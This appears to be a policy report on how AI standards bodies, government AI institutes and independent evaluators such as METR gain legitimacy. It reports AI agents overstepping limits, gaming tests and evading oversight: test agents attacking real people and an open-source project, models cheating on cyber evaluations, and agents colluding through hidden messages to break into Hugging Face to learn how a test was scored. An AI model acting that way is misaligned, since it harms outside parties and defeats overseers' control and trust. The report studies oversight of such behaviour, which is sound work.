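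Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in the committee, five of them from the unit that supervises the AI Act. They attend meetings and advise on the law, but they don't draft or vote. Yet when Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them. The committee's online platform lists the national body that appointed each expert, but not their employer. The Commission, which has a duty of "detailed monitoring", therefore had no official figures on how many of the drafters worked for AI companies.

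The best evidence on the committee's makeup is a survey that its own inclusiveness group ran in spring 2025, which 146 of 195 eligible participants (75%) answered. The Commission says the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. That would be a surprisingly balanced committee, but the survey cannot quite establish it because 49 people did not answer. Suppose that 74 of the 146 respondents, just over half, belonged to those categories. Their share of the committee would be 38% if all 49 non-respondents worked for industry, and 63% if none did.

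The label "independent" adds to the uncertainty, because a self-employed consultant paid by a large AI company could choose it in good faith. The IETF has the same problem when it caps the number of members from one employer, because its rules do not define affiliation. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to name their clients, which would partly solve the problem.

Numbers are also a poor measure of influence. The EU funds four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers in standards work of every kind. The grants average about 1.65 million euros a year for the small firms' group and 366,000 for the trade unions. The small firms' group, Small Business Standards, has a strong position because it leads the working group on quality and risk management, while the environmental group mostly monitors the AI work. The national bodies cast the votes,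 and the four organisations report that weak participation at national level reduces their influence in Europe.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that the process was "heavily unbalanced" in favour of a few large companies. It wanted the Commission to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, including those on conflicts of interest. The Commission objected that those rules would exclude people who work for AI providers, whose knowledge the committee needs. It also said that companies are the main users of the standards and that their active part in the process is reasonable. This answers the demand to exclude people with a conflict of interest, but not the demand to disclose who they are. Disclosure would deprive the committee of expertise only if some experts refused to take part under their own names. On disclosure, the Commission said only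 that someone would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that its checks on finished standards were meaningful. But she encouraged it to use the means it had to make the bodies more open, and made a series of non-binding suggestions. The European Ombudsman repeated that request two days later in the title of *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

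The European Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one that governs European standardisation. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, an analysis for the open-source advocacy group OpenForum Europe, Adach (2026) reports that the proposal includes new transparency and inclusivity requirements. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which represents employers, unions and other civil society groups and advises the EU, has asked for further changes in this direction. Its *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* calls inclusiveness essential for a legitimate system. It also insists that standards must remain technical tools and not interfere with workers' rights, which may be hard to ensure when the standards cover software that ranks job applicants.

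### Compared with Kobe

In both 1992 and 2025, a senior board decided that the people doing the technical work were too slow and acted at its own meeting, which drew a protest about procedure.

| | The Internet, 1992 | AI Act standards, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who stepped in | The IAB, which overrode the IESG's plan | The Technical Boards, which overrode the working groups' usual role |
| Reason for haste | A shortage of addresses and room in routing tables | A legal deadline |
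| What they decided | The basis of a new protocol | Who would finish six drafts, and whether a final vote was necessary |
| Where critics argued | Public mailing lists | A confidential committee, and a letter that reached the press |
| The response | The IAB gave way within two weeks | The boards defended the measures, and the committee's chair adjusted how to apply them |
| What followed | The engineers changed who chose their leaders | The Ombudsman made suggestions, and the Commission proposed a new law |

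The European boards left the content of the standards alone. They didn't tell companies which method to use to measure bias, whereas the IAB had named a protocol. The project leaders therefore objected to a closed process, much as Steve Deering had in 1992, but without his technical dispute. That made their protest narrower and easier to accommodate. It also gave outsiders less to rally around, though confidentiality rules would have kept most of them from following the argument anyway.

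The Technical Boards also had a better mandate than the IAB, which was unelected and had no law telling it to act quickly. An elected parliament had set the date for the AI Act, and the national bodies had their own delegates on the boards. But in both cases the deadline was less firm than the people invoking it suggested. CIDR made the supply of Internet addresses last longer, and the EU postponed its own rules. In 2025 a change in the law could extend the deadline without any new technology, and the Commission proposed one within weeks of backing the boards' shortcut.

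The two groups' leverage differed even more. The IETF's engineers built and ran the network, so a protocol they refused to implement was unlikely to be adopted. The experts in JTC 21 could stop work, but the AI Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if the standards fall short. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no current plans to do so, but would reconsider if finished standards failed its assessment. A prolonged fight over consensus could therefore have ended with officials writing the rules that the practitioners wanted to write themselves.

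## Where do government AI institutes get their authority?

Most government institutes that test advanced AI models cannot write binding rules, unlike the European Commission. Britain set up the first in November 2023, and the United States, Japan, France and others followed. Developers mostly give the institutes access to their models voluntarily, and nobody has to adopt their methods, so the institutes' authority has to come from something other than legal force.

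### Testing by invitation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. According to its home page, it is a directorate of the government's science department, so unlike most regulators it has no statute of its own. In the institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government gave it the job of informing policymakers and providing technical tools for regulation.

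Britain's government AI institute has no legal right to see a company's models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute relies on the companies' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory access among ten gaps in Britain's approach (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

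Companies have reasons to cooperate anyway. The institute tests models from competing developers, so it can compare them, which no single company can do. In 2024 AISI also argued that state-backed evaluators can bring national security information into their tests. A company's staff may not know which steps hold back a real weapons programme, because that knowledge is secret. Under Joseph Raz's test of authority, a developer would have good reason to defer to the institute on that question, but much less reason to defer on how its own model works. Companies may also prefer a friendly tester to a new law.

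In September 2026, according to Politico, the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The American and British institutes had agreed in April 2024 to share access to models, but that agreement did not prevent the request. Access resumed after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, concluded that the institute could no longer take early access for granted and urged it to do more work that does not depend on it.

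### What the institute gives away

Much of that other work is already public. AISI has posted dozens of evaluations and methods papers, along with software that anyone can use. In April 2024 it released Inspect, its framework for running tests on language models. In June 2026 it published an Engineering Playbook that describes the rest of its testing system in five layers, with links to the code where it exists. AISI wrote that other organisations could use the playbook as a model for building "their own AISI".

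Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, already use Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think that with steady government support it could become the de facto standard tool for the whole industry. Such software also includes its makers' decisions, such as how to record and score what an agent did. Because Inspect is open, users can read and change those decisions.

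Publication also helps outsiders judge whether the institute's dependence on companies has softened its findings. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of cyber skills. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people build on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Neither finding is favorable to the developers, but the institute also has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft and works voluntarily with Anthropic and OpenAI, and outsiders cannot see which results it leaves out.

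### The institute's own accident

In July 2026 the institute found that, in a small number of runs of one of its tests, AI agents had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. The test measured how well the agents could carry out cyberattacks, and the institute had given them Internet access because a real attacker would have it. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm followed, according to AISI (2026).

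The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* that the actions came from both Anthropic and OpenAI agents. The institute had given agents more access than it could safely supervise. This was awkward for an organisation whose main asset is its skill, especially as it understood better than most how agents probe their surroundings. In March it had released a benchmark of whether agents can break out of their sandboxes (closed test environments). In April it had described an agent that worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity from inside a sandbox.

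AISI's response was fairly thorough. It paused its most dangerous cyber tests and promised that, before restarting them, it would tighten limits on Internet access, add live monitoring, and review how it designs the tests and their environments. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped. About eight weeks after the disclosure, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that the changes were in place and most testing could resume. On 23 October it published a further inquiry into why the model had acted as it did, and Anthropic carried out its own analysis.

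This is decent evidence of honesty, since the institute named the model, admitted its own part and gave the public a list of promises to check. It is weaker evidence of accountability, because the institute largely investigated itself. The timing also made disclosure easier, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed similar failures (Alspach, 2026, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*).

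### Best practice first, standards later

On 22 September the British Prime Minister told the United Nations General Assembly that the UK would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. On 12 October the institute published its plan to help deliver this, which includes an offer to develop practices that could lead to formal standards and a disclaimer about mandating requirements.

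The AI Security Institute argued that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. If so, testing a model just before release, the institute's best-known service, comes too late to catch some of them. The institute therefore wants to work with developers and others on practices and controls for the development stage. That work requires knowing more about what happens inside companies, but the institute still has no right to that information.

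The disclaimer is partly a statement of fact, because the institute has no power to mandate anything. It probably also helps keep companies in the discussion, because an engineer may speak more freely about a failed control to an official who cannot make rules based on it.

The plan resembles the IETF's approach, where people try something before standardising it, and it relies on practitioners for its legitimacy. The danger is capture by the leading developers. If only they help write the practices, a standards committee may eventually receive a text that those companies already follow and that smaller firms or civil society groups will find hard to reopen. The institute could reduce this risk by publishing drafts and answering objections before a practice becomes established, as a standards body would have to do later.

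### An American centre with three names

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that standardised ML-KEM. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release.

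In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new remit included serving as the industry's main government contact for testing and assessing foreign models. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and NIST's recent documents use "SI" where earlier ones used "AI". The British institute and the international network of institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names.

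Through all this, companies have kept cooperating with the centre by choice, but the centre has become less stable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story published by ABC News, reports these changes and puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year. That is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, so Britain spends something like $80 million despite having far fewer leading AI companies. A centre that loses directors and staff on a small budget will struggle to keep the expertise that makes companies want its help.

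### A framework that outsiders could not read

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked AI companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them to the public. By early July officials were negotiating voluntary standards for such releases with the companies, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026).

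On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating new models, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details of its contents, but the White House planned to discuss it with industry the next day. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework publicly.

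The framework has a good claim to top-down legitimacy because it comes from an elected president's order. It does badly on process. Companies invited to the White House could learn what it required, but hospitals choosing an AI system could not use it to judge suppliers, and researchers could not read it to check for mistakes. Even the committee writing Europe's AI standards, which keeps its working papers confidential, must release each draft for public comment.

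Later in September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. This was apparently the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the White House and some of the companies published. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that left other questions unanswered. One of them, raised in the AP story, is how the government will monitor whether companies keep their promises, which the administration had not explained by early November.

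### Did the centre stop publishing?

Two former government officials told the AP, in a story dated 8 November, that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

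Two anonymous sources are weak evidence, and CAISI was never independent of the executive branch, just as the British institute is not independent of ministers. But an informal line of authority makes decisions harder to trace. If the Commerce Secretary orders a change to a report, there may be a memo that Congress can ask for, while a remark in a meeting leaves much less of a record.

The second claim was that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Since August, members of Congress had been asking why it no longer published its reports on the safety of certain AI systems. But the centre and the rest of NIST have issued several documents since the summer.

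| Date (2026) | Document | Issued by |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Test results for Kimi K3, a Chinese model | The centre and the British institute |
| October | Ten practices for handling incidents | CAISSI, the NSA and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency |
| 2 November | Report on a May workshop about incidents | NIST's cybersecurity programme |
| 9 November | Draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems | NIST's cybersecurity programme |
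| 24 November | Draft on measuring how much AI helps people | CAISSI |

The two documents from early November are little evidence of whether CAISSI is still publishing, since a different part of NIST issued them. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarised a meeting of more than 400 people, and NIST (2026) is taking comments on the draft catalogue until 18 December. But CAISSI did issue the October practices and the draft of 24 November, so the claim that it stopped publishing fits only its reports on particular models. The Kimi K3 results are the last joint results with CAISSI on the British institute's list.

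Guidance covers how companies should test or run their systems, while a report on a named model shows the public how that model performed and can embarrass its developer. An administration that wanted to avoid upsetting the industry could allow guidance and hold back reports, so the new guidance does not prove that CAISI is independent. But CAISI may have stopped publishing reports for other reasons, such as a shortage of staff. The AP compared it with the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, shares the data and sets national standards. CAISI's job also includes testing, but it has no duty to publish the results.

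*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, gives useful guidance. It defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. It treats actions that an attacker tricked an agent into taking as instructed, so they do not count as the primary cause of a control incident. The British accident meets this definition. The guidance recommends giving agents only the access they need, sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, and assuming that agents will often find and exploit security mistakes. The British institute made similar changes after its accident. The agencies also advise companies to notify the government and share information publicly, though the centre itself has stayed silent about the models it has tested.

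NIST's November draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), deals with "uplift", meaning how much more people can do with an AI model than without it. Evaluators can measure it by giving two groups the same task and letting only one use the model. Suppose that 1 beginner in 100 succeeds alone and 3 in 100 succeed with help. The model has tripled the success rate, or added two percentage points, and anyone who sets a safety limit has to decide which figure to use. That decision involves judgement about risk as well as statistics, which is a good reason to let people outside government see the method early. The draft is open for comment until 22 February, 90 days after publication.

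NIST has also started a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It could fill part of the gap left by the missing reports if the results are public and cover safety.

### Ten members and one guide

The institutes also work together through a network that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In July 2026 they met in Seoul, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed their first guide to best practice, as described in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

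The guide is for third-party evaluators. It covers defining a test's purpose, choosing suitable benchmarks, making results comparable, getting the best performance out of a model ("elicitation"), keeping logs and finding errors. Without enough elicitation, a dangerous model can look harmless, so testers might need to improve the instructions or supply better tools.

Test results from different institutes can be hard to compare. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 20% of attempts, an institute that gives it a single attempt will probably record a failure. An institute that gives it ten independent attempts and counts any success has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of recording that the model can do the task. Both have measured correctly, yet a minister who read the two reports might think the model had improved between them. The British institute has found that raising the cap on the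 computing power an agent could use also changed its measured ability, and even how fast the field seemed to be advancing.

No member can force another to test in a particular way, so the guide's authority depends on the institutes' agreement and on evaluators finding it useful. The announcement describes the guide as agreed between institutes with leading expertise, but gives no decision rule and mentions no public consultation. Companies and civil society groups came to the Seoul event, but the guide was complete or nearly complete by then.

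The guide received some outside scrutiny indirectly, because it builds on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a US draft that CAISI opened for public comment until 31 March 2026. Anyone in the world could comment, though they were commenting on a US document. Writing the first draft gave NIST influence over what the other members later agreed, much as a working implementation gives an engineer influence at the IETF. If the White House did start to shape CAISI's work, the effects could therefore reach the other members' guidance.

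Members have also published their own views on questions the network has not settled. Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete AI systems instead of the underlying model alone. France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision a test would inform, and what result would change it. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about the purpose and method of a test while withholding details that could help an attacker, such as datasets on chemical weapons or ways to bypass a model's safeguards. By that reasoning, CAISSI could have good reasons to cut parts of a report on a model, but security alone would rarely justify publishing nothing.

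The network has skill and publishes its advice, but its membership limits how far it can speak for the world. China, which makes some of the most capable open models, and India are not members, and Kenya is the only African member. An evaluator in Brazil can still use the guide because it works, but Brazil's government had no say in it. The members' next guidance will focus on AI agents, the kind of system that got out of hand in the British institute's test.

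## Why accept the word of independent evaluators?

The British institute is part of a government, but METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, has no legal or government backing. Yet AI companies have copied its methods. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said every leading developer should let outsiders like METR work inside the company.

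An organisation without a mandate can set a standard by doing something useful that others copy. METR worked out a way for developers to tie their safeguards to measured capabilities, so that they plan stronger protection for models that can do more dangerous things. METR reports that many developers have since adopted policies built on this idea. It also publishes a comparison of the elements those policies share, last updated in December 2025, which companies can use as a starting point for new policies.

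METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that a model completes about half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. METR has published notes on how much the modelling assumptions affect the results. It has also released Hawk, its software for running tests at large scale, and METR (2026) reports that at least one government unit uses it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

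### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to exchange messages and planned the attack together. On 28 July, METR published a template for how outsiders could investigate such an incident. According to The Decoder, it covered what the agents did and why, whether training had caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR's team arrived at OpenAI's offices the next evening.

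OpenAI had invited the evaluators and set the dates they could examine. The team consisted of two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. It worked on seven questions, six of which resembled questions in METR's template. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. The agreed scope excluded some of the template's hardest questions, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's fixes would work. It also excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems.

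METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a visit that grew from two days to six. The main evidence was transcripts of each agent's actions and reasoning.

| Visit | Transcripts METR had | Share of the agents' message activity they covered |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 30% |
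| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Just over 90% |

OpenAI chose the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out what was missing, METR took 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could find the author of only three of those. METR reported this as a limitation in its next draft. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, got a similar result, and invited the team back to work with about 1,200 transcripts it had selected with a simple search. With these, METR traced 99 of 100 messages. If the transcripts had covered the authors of only 95% of the messages, a random sample of 100 would give a result at least this good about once in 27 tries.

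METR had no right to any of this data. It probably got more because OpenAI knew that the published report would describe the gaps.

The team could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems directly, though it interviewed nine researchers. The text was far too long for three people to read, so AI agents read most of it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but could not rule it out.

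METR published its findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's account. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI could redact anything non-public. It allowed METR to quote thirty excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but METR's private version had over a hundred. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

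METR's investigators also wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. Any evaluator who works by invitation faces the same pressure, and a funding disclosure would not reveal it.

A month later a US Senate subcommittee invited METR's president to a hearing on "rogue AI". In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) stressed that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had been observed doing. By then the heads of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. There was also hostility, but the criticism Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* was about the investigators' connections, not their findings.

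### Five conditions

On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that sets out five conditions for such arrangements. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and a member of METR's policy staff.

The letter begins with independence. An evaluator that sells other services to a company may soften a finding to keep the contract. The signatories therefore rule out evaluators that a frontier developer owns or governs, or that do other significant business with one. They also rule out any payment that depends on the findings. Evaluators must keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. Anthropic has engaged both METR and Accenture, and the rule about other business matters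 more for a large consulting firm like Accenture than for a nonprofit like METR.

The signatories also want each company to bring in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and to let them say publicly where they disagree. A company that picks only one evaluator can pick a lenient one, and even a strict evaluator has blind spots. METR, for example, concentrates on whether people could lose control of AI systems, so it might miss a danger in biology. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, and in October it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

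Transparency helps prevent a company from advertising an outside review while hiding its terms or unwelcome parts. Under the letter, evaluators would publish their methods, their findings and what access they had. Companies could redact material only temporarily and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators could also speak directly to the company's board, which would make it harder for managers to suppress a warning.

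Fear of a lawsuit or lost income could keep evaluators from reporting embarrassing findings. The signatories therefore ask for protection from retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report. These protections would do more to secure an evaluator's budget than to ensure they are invited to evaluate again.

The last condition for accepting evaluators' word is that they have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Without that access, the company chooses the evidence they see. For example, the transcripts METR had on its second visit to OpenAI covered less than a third of the activity.

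GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper by researchers at several institutions, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for escalating concerns. Several of these recommendations also appear in AEF-1, a standard for evaluators that the nonprofits METR, SecureBio and Transluce have begun to use.

### Access on the company's terms

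Anthropic tried much of this in October, when six METR staff moved in with company equipment and "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company has no veto over their conclusions, according to Boero (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

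METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable worry, and the letter's exception for intellectual property may well cover it. But the redactions left readers with METR's conclusions and a table of what METR could and could not discuss.

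Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company cannot take away. The point about authority is right, because Anthropic could end METR's access whenever it liked, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisor.

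So far, METR has kept its access to Anthropic after contradicting the company. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic widened METR's access that autumn. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risks had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The relationship would face a harder test if METR found that a profitable model was too dangerous to sell.

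### Money, friends and a movement

METR is funded mainly by donations. It refuses money from AI companies and from the employees of frontier developers, though it accepts free use of their models. Its donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew and Packard foundations, Britain's AI Security Institute, and pooled funds such as that of Longview Philanthropy. The list is varied but gives no amounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether METR depends on a few of these donors.

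Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, looked at the forum's members as a group and found that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures". These ties do not show that any evaluation was wrong, and Bak-Coleman's point is mainly about whether the public can trust the arrangement.

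Charging the companies would not solve the problem, because evaluators would then depend on customers instead of donors. Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as in established industries. The letter allows payment as long as it does not depend on the findings.

METR has close personal ties to AI companies. Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR, and that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre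 that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) writes that the forum's standard, AEF-1, covers evaluators' current employment but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore be considering a much better-paid job at the company while writing the report on it. Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

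AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well suited to evaluating its models. The European Commission made a similar case for keeping AI companies' staff in its standards committee. In both cases, the need for expertise is a good reason to let such people take part, but it doesn't justify hiding their ties or rule out a waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have just assessed.

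Critics also object to evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have spent heavily on preventing AI catastrophes. These links could create the opposite bias to company ties, because someone who already expects a catastrophe may read ambiguous evidence as alarming, while someone with friends at the company may read it as reassuring. The same person could have both biases, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

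Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators, argued in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but they could check the judgement calls for themselves and tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. In METR's check on the OpenAI transcripts, for example, any reader can follow the sampling and the arithmetic, though Cotra conceded that the team had not shared its prompts or code. Transparency is a much weaker reason to accept evaluators' word when a company redacts most of the important evidence, as Anthropic did in November.

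### Evaluators as practitioners

The engineers who revolted in 1992 spoke as practitioners because they would have to build whatever the IETF chose. Evaluators do not train models, so their agreement about how a developer should work is like the battery chemists' advice in the charger example. It may well be right, but evaluators have no standing to insist that developers follow it.

Independent evaluators do practise evaluation, though, so they must follow any rules they agree on for sampling transcripts, reporting redactions or identifying conflicts of interest. The government institutes that agreed on a guide for testing are in much the same position. AEF-1 is a practitioner standard in that sense, while most of the open letter consists of demands on companies. The developers' own association has been more guarded, saying that outside assessments may help "in appropriate contexts" (Frontier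 Model Forum, 2025).

Evaluators also have a stake in a rule that every company must host them, because it gives them access and influence. And if the forum's members share donors and former colleagues, agreement among its twelve organisations is weaker evidence than twelve independent opinions would be. The letter's wider list of names helps, because it includes people such as Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who lead no organisation that would place staff in a company's offices.

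Cotra thinks it is too early for a consensus on the harder question of how to measure the risk of losing control, because there are no settled methods and companies' safety claims are too vague to verify. In this view, standards will first need much more public evidence. The closest equivalent to running code would be a test that a second team repeats with the same result. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. No other team can yet repeat METR's work on the July incident, because OpenAI holds the transcripts and has cut off access to the main model, even for its own researchers.

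## How much say should researchers inside AI companies have?

METR's investigators had to ask OpenAI for the transcripts they read, while OpenAI's staff could search all the transcripts. Employees also work with models that nobody outside has used. In November 2026, many of them doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI could ever safely release the newest of these models, according to a report with more than two dozen sources (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Without insiders' help, anyone writing a safety standard for such models has to guess at some of what it should cover.

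Insiders also know which safeguards work and what they cost. Anthropic (February 2026) reported that it had blocked, at reasonable cost, requests and answers that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Protecting a model against theft was much harder, and Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND's view that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". A committee that didn't know this could easily demand security that no company can currently provide.

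Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that a beginner could make a weapon with their help. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

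By Raz's test, a legislator has good reason to defer to these researchers about what a model can do and which safeguards are practical. But researchers know no more than other people about how much danger the public should accept in return for a better product, and their employers have the same conflict of interest as the charger makers, because they earn more from some answers than from others.

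### From company policy to state law

One practice went from a company document to a state law in two years. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safeguards to measured capabilities, an idea METR also developed. Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached a set level of capability. Anthropic's staff wrote the policy and its board approved it.

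Anthropic hoped that competitors would copy its Responsible Scaling Policy and that it would eventually become a voluntary standard or shape the law. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed Anthropic.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, notes that 17 Chinese developers made similar promises. The companies had now made public promises to governments,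 but each still chose its own thresholds and nobody could enforce the promises. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments, but they could do little to make it comply.

The EU's AI Act then made risk management a legal duty for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice, completed in July 2025, sets out the details. Its signatories must adopt a "Safety and Security Framework" and give it to the Commission's AI Office. Pistillo thought the code's second draft contained essentially the core of the companies' own policies. A company that refuses to sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

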